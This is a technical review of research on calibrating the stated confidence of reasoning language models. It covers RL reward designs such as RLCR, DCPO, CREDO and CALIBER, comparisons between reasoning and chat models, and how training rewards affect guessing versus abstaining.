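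Interference can still arise from the way RLCR assigns credit. A correct response with stated confidence q receives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)², which is at least 0, and a wrong one receives −q², which is at most 0. A wrong response therefore never receives a higher reward than a correct one, in line with the theorem. But GRPO applies each response's advantage to every token in it. Suppose all four responses in a group are correct, three with a confidence of 0.9 and one with 0.1. The first three receive 0.99 each and the last receives 0.19, well below the average of 0.79. Training then makes the entire last response less likely, including its correct reasoning.

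The opposite happens when every response in a group is wrong. The response with the lowest confidence earns the highest reward, so training reinforces its faulty reasoning. With plain RLVR, the model would learn nothing from either group.

Accuracy and calibration can conflict during training even if there is no trade-off between them at the optimum. At the optimum, the model gives its best answer with calibrated confidence, so no response needs correcting. But a training run starts from an overconfident model and may last only a few hundred steps, during which some updates that improve calibration also damage the reasoning.

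### What happens when the two rewards are separated

Ma and colleagues propose decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), which avoids this interference. It trains the reasoning and answer tokens only on correctness, and the tokens that state the confidence only on a confidence reward. The confidence target is the average of the response's own correctness (1 or 0) and its group's success rate, which is a steadier signal than a single result. When the team removed this separation, average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

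DCPO's confidence reward has its own flaw because it uses absolute error, which is not a proper score. Suppose a model solves a question in 70% of its attempts and cannot tell which attempts are right. The target is 0.85 for correct responses and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average absolute error is smallest at the more common target, so the model earns the most reward by stating a confidence of 0.85 instead of 0.70.

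Other papers have since compared the same methods while introducing their own. They include *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026). The table shows results on the kind of task used in training. All the models started from Qwen3-8B except those in *CALIBER*, which started from two models made by Cohere. *CALIBER* also did not test DCPO with separate rewards.

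| Comparison | RLVR accuracy | RLCR accuracy | DCPO accuracy | RLCR ECE | DCPO ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% | 0.159 | 0.217 |
| Fan and colleagues, code | 58.1% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 0.075 | 0.153 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 0.145 | 0.122 |
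| Finlay and colleagues, 7B, mathematics | 78.9% | 78.6% | – | 0.092 | – |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B, mathematics | 83.3% | 82.6% | – | 0.029 | – |

RLCR's effect on accuracy ranges from a loss of about 4 points to a gain. Ma and colleagues found the largest loss, which comes mainly from two AIME sets of only 30 problems each. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, RLCR scored 90.2% and RLVR 90.4%. The prompt also affects accuracy, since the RLVR model's average fell from 60.4% to 57.4% when the prompt asked for its confidence as well. Fan and colleagues found losses of 2 to 3 points, which are better evidence that RLCR lowers accuracy because they are averaged over three training runs.

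DCPO's accuracy was above RLVR's or within half a point of it in all four comparisons, so separating the rewards seems to protect accuracy. DCPO's effect on calibration is less reliable. In the mathematics runs by Fan and colleagues, its ECE was 0.217, no better than plain RLVR's 0.199.

### Getting stated confidence to move

A model that rarely states low confidence gives reinforcement learning little chance to reward it, and Wang and colleagues calculate how much this slows learning. If a model states value i with probability πᵢ, the update to that value's logit (the raw number behind its probability) is

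πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where uᵢ is the expected score of that value and J is the model's current average score. If a model states 0.4 in one response out of a thousand, the update towards 0.4 is tiny even when 0.4 is exactly right.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and replaces the confidence stated in each with a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are correct, the target is 0.8 for the correct responses and 0.3 for the wrong ones. CalibSFT then selects equal numbers of responses for every target value so that the model learns to use the whole scale. The model learns confidence from all the selected responses but reasoning only from the correct ones.

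Starting RLCR from CalibSFT lowered its average ECE on eight sets of mathematics problems from 0.145 to 0.086, raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86, and increased its accuracy by about 2 points. ECE also fell for the four other confidence-training methods tested. Supervised fine-tuning contributed much of the improvement in calibration, since CalibSFT without reinforcement learning had an ECE of 0.142, about the same as RLCR alone.

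Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, calculates confidence from token probabilities instead of sampling a number. When a model writes "0.9", the reward scores that number but doesn't show whether a higher or lower one would have scored better. CREDO adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and divides the probability of the "high" token by the combined probability of the two. Because the resulting confidence is a smooth function of the model's parameters, training can minimise its squared error directly, as in ordinary supervised learning. CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose correctness differs most from the model's confidence.

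In one training run on mathematics, CREDO reached an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.167 and 0.84 for RLCR. Its accuracy was 75.3%, above RLVR's 71.7%. When the team kept CREDO's two tokens but trained them only through the reward instead of directly, ECE rose to 0.262.

A simpler method came close to CREDO on mathematics. The team trained a plain RLVR model and added a small classifier that predicted from the model's internal state whether each answer was right. The classifier's ECE on mathematics was 0.106 and its AUROC was 0.90, but on code its ECE was 0.125, compared with CREDO's 0.052. A developer who wants calibrated confidence in mathematics may therefore not need to change how the model learns to answer.

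### What the confidence should predict

DCPO, CalibSFT and CREDO all mix a question's success rate with the correctness of a particular response. Finlay and colleagues argue that before reasoning, a model can only estimate how often it solves such a question, while afterwards it can also judge the solution it has written. Their method, CALIBER, has the model state its confidence at both points, and trains the first estimate on the group's success rate and the second on the response's own correctness.

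For the 7-billion-parameter model, the second confidence had an ECE of 0.028 on held-out mathematics problems, compared with 0.059 for the best method with a single confidence. Accuracy was 78.0%, about a percentage point below RLVR's. The team chose which checkpoint to report based on results on these same problems, so small differences in ECE deserve little weight.

To test whether matching the targets matters, they swapped the two. On mathematics, the swap barely changed the smaller model's ECE (0.024) but raised the larger model's from 0.022 to 0.087. On three sets of questions from other fields, the swapped version had a higher ECE at both sizes. These results support their argument, mostly for unfamiliar questions.

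A fourth approach, in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), trains a model so that agreement among its sampled answers, rather than its stated confidence, becomes a reliable sign of correctness. For each question, the researchers sample eight answers and judge which ones mean the same thing. In addition to the usual correctness reward, a correct answer receives a bonus equal to the share of the other answers that agree with it, and a wrong answer receives a bonus equal to the share that disagree with it.

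Suppose that four of the eight answers are correct, three repeat one mistake and one makes a different mistake. The agreement reward is 3/7 for each correct answer, 5/7 for each repeated mistake and 1 for the different mistake. On its own, this reward would favour scattered mistakes over correct answers. Yu and colleagues therefore keep the correctness reward and gradually increase the weight on the agreement reward as correct answers become more common.

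They group the samples by meaning and calculate confidence from how the samples are split between the groups. Confidence is 1 if all the samples agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two answers. Averaged over four sets of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.108 for a Llama model, from 0.259 to 0.111 for a Qwen model and from 0.201 to 0.130 for a Mistral model. On HotpotQA, which they used for training, the models were 1 to 4 points less accurate than the same models after plain RLVR.

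### Where the gains fail to transfer

A model that is well calibrated on the kind of task it was trained on can be much less so on another. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, RLCR's ECE on code was 0.075 after training on code but 0.228 after training on mathematics. CREDO transferred better from code to mathematics, with an ECE of 0.117 compared with 0.170 for RLCR.

CalibSFT lowered RLCR's ECE on eight sets of general questions from 0.312 to 0.182, which is still twice its ECE on mathematics. The model became less overconfident, but its confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers only slightly better, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to 0.71. Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT lowered AUROC on these questions from 0.66 to 0.61.

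The agreement reward transferred least well to MS MARCO, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. The Mistral model's ECE fell only from 0.301 to 0.251 there, compared with a fall from 0.256 to 0.097 on HotpotQA.

Accuracy can also fall outside the training task. Finlay and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter RLCR model answered 42.8% of GPQA's science questions correctly, compared with 59.9% for the RLVR model, although the two were almost equally accurate on mathematics. The other confidence-trained models of that size scored between 55.7% and 61.4%, so this loss is not typical.

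The hardest case was SimpleQA, whose factual questions the Cohere models almost never answered correctly. After CALIBER training on mathematics, the smaller model was right 5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.296, which implies an average confidence of about 35%. The larger model was no more accurate, and its average confidence was about 45%. Plain RLVR produced far worse calibration, with ECEs of 0.789 and 0.942. The models usually solved their training problems, which may be why they did not learn to state very low confidence on a subject where they got almost every question wrong.

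## Why reasoning models can look better calibrated than chat models

When researchers compared the same model before and after RLVR, its stated confidence usually stayed very high and poorly predicted which answers were right. Yet several teams have found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than chat models, the instruction-tuned versions not trained in long reasoning. Others have found reasoning models badly overconfident. Most of these results are compatible, because the teams compared different models, measured different kinds of confidence, and often tested distilled models instead of models trained with RLVR.

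### Six reasoning models and their chat counterparts

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), Yoon, Kim and colleagues compared six reasoning models with chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two datasets contained factual questions: TriviaQA and NonambigQA, whose questions have only one reading. The other four were the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two collections of hard multiple-choice questions. Each model had to reason about the question, assess its confidence, and choose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

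The table shows results for three families. OR1-Preview is a version of R1-Distill-Qwen that the company Skywork trained further with RLVR.

| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | SuperGPQA (non-maths) accuracy | SuperGPQA ECE | SuperGPQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (chat) | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 33.3% | 0.431 | 0.522 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 40.1% | 0.245 | 0.537 |
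| OR1-Preview | 73.8% | 0.052 | 0.795 | 42.8% | 0.186 | 0.593 |
| GLM-4 (chat) | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 40.2% | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| GLM-Z1 | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 40.2% | 0.327 | 0.572 |
| EXAONE-3.5 (chat) | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 23.8% | 0.494 | 0.567 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 30.9% | 0.396 | 0.542 |

Higher accuracy does not explain the whole improvement. The chat model GLM-4 and the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered the same share of SuperGPQA questions correctly, but their average confidence, estimated as accuracy plus ECE, was about 86% and 73% respectively. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence levels. R1-Distill-Qwen used more of the scale, though it rarely went below 55%.

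Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. In the three exceptions, the chat model had the higher AUROC. This count is probably a little too favourable, because it seems to leave out ECE on the multiple-choice sets. R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly worse ECE than its chat counterpart on MMLU-Pro mathematics (0.105 against 0.094). The preprint also gives identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode on all six datasets, which is almost certainly a copying error. Without those two models, the reasoning models still had a clear advantage, doing better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC together in 20 of 24 combinations.

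### What the long reasoning contributes

Yoon and colleagues attribute the advantage to "slow thinking", meaning exploring alternatives, checking and backtracking. They first stopped each model's reasoning at every tenth of its length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. On the factual datasets, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily in nearly every case as their reasoning progressed. The chat models showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before any reasoning.

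The team then used GPT-4.1 to edit R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, removing either the phrases that express doubt or the alternatives and backtracking. After each edit, R1-Distill-Qwen stated its confidence again.

| Reasoning given to the model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No explicit assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
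| No phrases such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking raised ECE about as much as removing the reasoning entirely, though it hardly changed accuracy. The edited text supports a single answer and contains none of the model's doubts, so the resulting overconfidence is not surprising. The experiment shows that the model's stated confidence depends partly on the doubts in its reasoning. Those doubts also helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, since AUROC fell without them. Explicit assessments of confidence mattered much less.

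Chat models also became better calibrated when Yoon and colleagues showed them three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning. ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5-Instruct and from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4. On NonambigQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.126, lower than its reasoning counterpart's 0.209. The abstract of the NeurIPS version of their paper describes this experiment as "fully isolating slow thinking as the source" of the gains. That goes too far, because the comparison prompt contained no examples, so some of the improvement may come from seeing any worked examples, or from seeing confidence levels below the top of the scale.

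Qwen3-32B provides a cleaner test because the user can switch its long reasoning on or off without changing the model's weights. In a separate experiment, the models expressed confidence by choosing a phrase such as "highly likely", with no number attached. Turning on long reasoning lowered Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778. Long reasoning can therefore improve stated confidence even when the training is the same. However, making the reasoning models continue by adding the word "Wait" did not reliably improve their calibration.

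### The advantage depends on how one asks

When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare probability such as 0.95, the reasoning models kept a lower ECE than their chat counterparts on TriviaQA, but on NonambigQA the advantage vanished or reversed in three of four pairs. GLM-Z1's ECE there was 0.306, compared with 0.217 for GLM-4. All four reasoning models still had a higher AUROC on both datasets, which means their confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. How closely their confidence matched their accuracy depended on the format.

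Other comparisons have found smaller differences. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports little difference between instruction-tuned and reasoning models on short factual questions, including TriviaQA, and suggests that such questions need little reasoning. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions, found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in instruction-tuned models. Reasoning models did slightly better, most clearly OpenAI's gpt-oss models on the harder datasets.

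### Better than a chat model, but still overconfident

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. When asked for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, the models typically gave more than 85, even for wrong answers. ECE was low on older, easier datasets and much higher on GPQA, SimpleQA and StrategyQA, whose questions require several implicit steps. For Gemini, accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −1 across the datasets, as expected if its confidence hardly changed with question difficulty. Claude was the best calibrated, with a correlation of −0.69.

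This is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' results, because Mei and colleagues tested no chat models for comparison. A reasoning model can be much better calibrated than its chat counterpart and still be overconfident, as GLM-Z1 was on SuperGPQA. In their published 2026 version, Mei and colleagues also describe their benchmarks as focused on knowledge-intensive tasks, where longer reasoning may help less than in mathematics.

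When Claude and o3-mini reasoned more, accuracy on GPQA rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy barely improved and ECE rose. On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, going from low to high effort raised o3-mini's ECE by 7 percentage points and Claude's by 2. Since accuracy on these questions is zero, ECE equals the average stated confidence, so the models became more confident in wrong answers.

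Researchers gave each model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to find flaws and judge the answer again. This made DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini better calibrated, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident.

### What the hidden states contain

A reasoning model that states its confidence poorly may still have better information about whether its answer is right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to train linear probes for Qwen3-14B and an 8-billion-parameter Ministral reasoning model. Each probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state just before the model writes its answer and estimates the chance that the answer will be right.

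On four factual datasets, the ECE of stated confidence was 5 to 38 times that of the probes. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's ECE was 0.015 on TriviaQA and 0.075 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.178 and 0.661 for stated confidence. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on answers labelled right or wrong. Rescaling Qwen's stated confidence with TriviaQA labels reduced its ECE on that dataset to 0.013, as low as the probe's. But on the other three datasets, the rescaled confidence had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with about 0.06 for the probe. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information missing from the stated confidence.

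The probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. It distinguished correct from incorrect answers to the same question only moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.65. It also misses consistent mistakes. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options, the probe still gave an average confidence of 0.67.

Qwen can learn to state the probe's score as its confidence. The researchers replaced the confidence in sampled responses with the probe's score and fine-tuned the Qwen3-14B base model on the result. Average ECE on the three unfamiliar datasets was 0.113, compared with 0.542 for the original reasoning model. Fine-tuning on the same kind of responses with the original confidence gave an ECE of 0.522. The study shows how much better calibrated stated confidence could be, but it does not include chat models, so it cannot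 show whether reasoning training improved or worsened calibration.

### Imitation and RLVR

R1-Distill-Qwen learned to reason by imitation, so its advantage over Qwen2.5-Instruct cannot be an effect of RLVR on its own answers. It also did not receive the chat model's preference training. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of imitation and RLVR by testing a chat model, a distilled model, and the same distilled model after RLVR. The RLVR models were DeepCoder, trained mainly on programming, and Skywork's OR1-Preview, trained mainly on mathematics. The table gives the ECE of verbalised confidence.

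| Model | AIME | GPQA | Logic puzzles | SimpleQA | FreshQA (factual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, chat | 0.760 | 0.469 | 0.540 | 0.625 | 0.436 |
| 14B, distilled | 0.342 | 0.244 | 0.265 | 0.719 | 0.523 |
| 14B, distilled, then RLVR | 0.222 | 0.225 | 0.222 | 0.705 | 0.514 |
| 32B, chat | 0.752 | 0.411 | 0.472 | 0.623 | 0.438 |
| 32B, distilled | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.152 | 0.702 | 0.483 |
| 32B, distilled, then RLVR | 0.183 | 0.174 | 0.074 | 0.624 | 0.442 |

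On the reasoning tasks, most of the improvement in calibration came with distillation. On AIME, much of that improvement was due to accuracy, which rose from 10% to 66% for the 32-billion-parameter model. On factual questions, the distilled models were worse calibrated than the chat models. That comparison is not quite even, because Zeng and colleagues scored only the questions a model attempted, and the chat models declined to answer many more.

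RLVR then lowered ECE in every comparison and raised AUROC in most. Higher accuracy does not always explain these improvements. On AIME, OR1-Preview was less accurate than the distilled model it started from (51% vs. 66%) but had a higher AUROC (0.93 vs. 0.81). Yoon and colleagues tested the same two models and found that ECE was lower after RLVR on all four multiple-choice sets but slightly higher on both factual sets.

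These results are more favourable to RLVR than the fixed-start experiments by Damani and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, in which stated confidence became less informative. The starting models may explain the difference. Damani and colleagues began with a base model that nearly always stated high confidence, and Ma and colleagues turned off long reasoning. DeepCoder and OR1-Preview started from models that already reasoned at length and expressed doubts while doing so.

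Zeng and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, one of the models that Mei and colleagues found overconfident. Its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.324, which is poor, but the chat model DeepSeek-V3 had an ECE of 0.515. R1 can therefore be described as well or poorly calibrated, depending on whether it is compared with a chat model or with perfect calibration.

### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

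*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares imitation and RLVR more fairly by starting every run from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and using the same pool of mathematics problems. One copy of the model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a distilled reasoning model, another by RLVR with GRPO, and a third by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

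They measured how concentrated the model's token probabilities were:

c = −(1/k) Σ log p(v), summed over the k most likely next tokens

With k = 2, for example, two tokens with probabilities of 50% each give c = 0.69, while tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% give c = 2.31. The team used c at the first token to predict whether the model would solve a problem, and averaged c over each finished solution to decide which solutions should vote on the answer. The table gives averages over four sets of mathematics problems.

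| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RLVR | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the RLVR model's confidence tended to be higher on problems it would fail. But this value describes only the model's choice of opening token, so it may reflect how the model usually starts solutions.

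In one experiment, researchers stopped solutions during reasoning when the model's confidence dropped. On the AIME problems, this worked best for the SFT model, whose accuracy on the 2024 set rose from 18.8% to 26.9% with 30% of the usual tokens. The RLVR model reached 25.1% with half the tokens but fell to 22.9% with 30% of them, because its confidence in correct and incorrect solutions was similar at first and differed only later. The model trained with on-policy distillation became more confident in its incorrect solutions than in its correct ones towards the end.

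After reasoning, only the RLVR model gained clearly from keeping its most confident solutions. More than half of its average gain came from the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems. These tests also depend only on the order of the confidence values, so they cannot show whether any model was calibrated.

### Which comparison supports which conclusion

Reasoning models can look well calibrated beside chat models because chat models are poorly calibrated. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from three families and found that instruction tuning raised confidence without a corresponding gain in accuracy. A reasoning model can therefore be better calibrated than a chat model but still worse calibrated than its own base model. Comparisons with base models are also difficult because base models are well calibrated mainly in their token probabilities and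 repeated samples, whereas the favourable results for reasoning models concern verbalised confidence.

The kind of confidence measured matters just as much after long reasoning. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, the probability of Qwen3-14B's answer tokens was a worse measure than its stated confidence on the unfamiliar datasets, with an average ECE of 0.695 against 0.542 and an AUROC of 0.586 against 0.715. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that reasoning inflated token confidence in models that answer questions about images, because the models copied a conclusion, as Yaldiz and colleagues found in text-only models. Agreement between repeated samples remained reliable and often improved.

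| Evidence | Compared with | Confidence | What differs | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, model pairs | Chat model | Verbalised | Training and long reasoning together | Reasoning models usually state confidence better than chat models |
| Yoon and colleagues, Qwen3 modes | Same weights | Verbalised | Long reasoning only | Long reasoning itself can improve stated confidence |
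| Zeng and colleagues, last step | Distilled model | Verbalised | RLVR | RLVR can help a model that already reasons at length |
| Damani and colleagues, Ma and colleagues | Same model before training | Verbalised and token | RLVR | RLVR can make confidence less informative |
| Li and colleagues | Same chat model | Token | SFT, RLVR or on-policy distillation | Each method makes confidence useful at a different stage |
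| Mei and colleagues | Perfect calibration | Verbalised | Amount of reasoning | Reasoning models remain overconfident on hard questions |
| *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* | A probe on the same model | Verbalised | Source of the confidence | Reasoning models hold better information than they state |

None of these studies follows one base model through chat training, distillation and RLVR while measuring the same kind of confidence with long reasoning on and off. Such an experiment could show how much of reasoning models' calibration advantage over chat models comes from long reasoning and how much from avoiding the damage chat training does to calibration.

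## Guessing, hedging and declining to answer

A model with well-calibrated confidence can still guess. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 20% confidence in each date of birth it gives. About four in five of those dates will be wrong, and users will have no warning if the model does not mention its doubt. The model could instead abstain (decline to give a definite answer) or hedge (give the answer but express doubt). Whether it guesses, abstains or hedges depends largely on what its training rewarded.

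### The price of a wrong answer

Under the usual RLVR reward of 1 or 0, a guess with a 0.2 chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer scores −3 instead, the same guess averages 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so abstaining is better.

More generally, let p be the chance of being right, c the cost of a wrong answer and a the reward for abstaining. Answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average, so it beats abstaining when

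p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining earns 0, the model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. In ordinary RLVR, wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, so any chance of being right justifies a guess.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks encourage hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods, by rewarding guesses over admissions of uncertainty. They prove that if a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On these benchmarks, a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, which gives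 developers competing on them a reason to prefer the model that guesses.

Errors of this kind begin in pretraining, before either kind of reward is used. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but ordinary grading discourages it.

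Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90%. Without a stated threshold, no single imperfect model is best, because the ranking depends on how heavily errors are penalised. Kalai and colleagues support their case with proofs and a survey of benchmarks. The evidence that a 1/0 reward reduces abstention comes from training experiments by other teams.

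### What RLVR does to abstention

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran the most direct test in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four Qwen and Llama models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on unanswerable questions, with instructions to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. On mathematical word problems with no solution, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. Abstention fell for all four models on all three test sets, usually to 2% or less. The models rarely abstained even before training, and RLVR made this weakness worse.

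The training problems all had answers, so the reward never directly favoured answering an impossible question. But "I don't know" always earned 0, while attempts sometimes earned 1. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that a 1/0 reward also quickly drove abstention to nearly zero in training with GRPO. Under this reward, GRPO never makes abstention more likely. An abstention gets a negative advantage if its group includes a correct answer. Otherwise, every reward in the group is 0 and nothing changes.

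*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One example is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which omits the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, have no known answer or depend on personal opinion. A Llama model judged whether each response abstained and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Asking for missing information or correcting a false premise counted as abstaining.

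In the best-known result, reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24 percentage points. The table shows the two comparisons behind that figure and results for successive stages of Tülu 3. Abstention is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer, averaged over the datasets.

| Starting model | Training added | Abstention before | Abstention after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
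|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 46% | 78% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Imitation of a reasoning model (s1.1) | 71% | 43% | 75% | 80% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | DPO | 43% | 53% | 65% | 74% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | RLVR | 53% | 51% | 74% | 75% |
| Tülu 3 70B, after SFT | DPO | 57% | 67% | 70% | 79% |
| Tülu 3 70B, after DPO | RLVR | 67% | 66% | 79% | 79% |

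The large losses came from imitation, so they are not evidence about RLVR on a model's own answers. Kirichenko and colleagues also conclude that RLVR degrades abstention, but in Tülu 3 the drop was only 1 or 2 points. That RLVR stage hardly changed accuracy either, and its KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Shi and colleagues' experiment is therefore stronger evidence that RLVR can cause harm, though only for models trained on mathematics.

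Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing facts missing from the question. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but it abstained no more often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. A prompt describing when to abstain made both reasoning and chat models abstain more often, with little increase in unnecessary abstention.

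### Paying for "I don't know"

Shi and colleagues also tested a reward for abstaining. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini had made these by, for example, deleting key information or introducing contradictions. On these problems, "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

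| Test | Measure | Ordinary RLVR | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems | Abstention | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions | Abstention | 9% | 99% |
| GSM8K | Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500 | Accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| Minerva (university mathematics and science) | Accuracy | 23% | 19% |
| AMC 2023 (competition problems) | Accuracy | 57% | 50% |

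The model lost up to 7 points of accuracy on solvable problems. It lost more accuracy when a larger share of the training problems were unanswerable. When half were unanswerable, the base model Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 45% on solvable problems, compared with 55% under ordinary RLVR.

Shi and colleagues take the 99% on factual questions as a sign that the model had learned the limits of its knowledge. But they didn't test it on any answerable factual questions, so it may simply answer "I don't know" to most factual questions. The reward also leaves much of the incentive to guess in place, because "I don't know" earns 0 on a solvable problem, the same as a wrong answer. The model therefore learns to spot faulty questions but gains nothing by abstaining on hard ones.

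A three-way reward covers both cases. In *TruthRL*, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so by the formula above, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds 50%. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" that can arise when GRPO uses this reward. If 15 of 16 attempts are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of about +3.87, exactly what a single correct answer among 15 wrong ones would get. A smaller penalty does not help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks in proportion. Early in training, when correct answers are rare, such groups can teach the model to abstain on everything. Its rewards are then all equal, so learning stops, even on questions it could have learned to solve.

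Later methods try to adjust the incentive. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining can substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward according to the results of other attempts at the same question. It matched the accuracy of a fixed three-way reward but abstained better on only 17 of 31 datasets. RLCR has the model answer and state its confidence instead of choosing whether to abstain, which leaves users to decide whether to rely on the answer.

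### What raters and reward models do to doubt

RLHF can reward "I don't know" without a special rule, but whether it does depends on the raters. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score different openings for replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to preferring the plain one more than 99% of the time.

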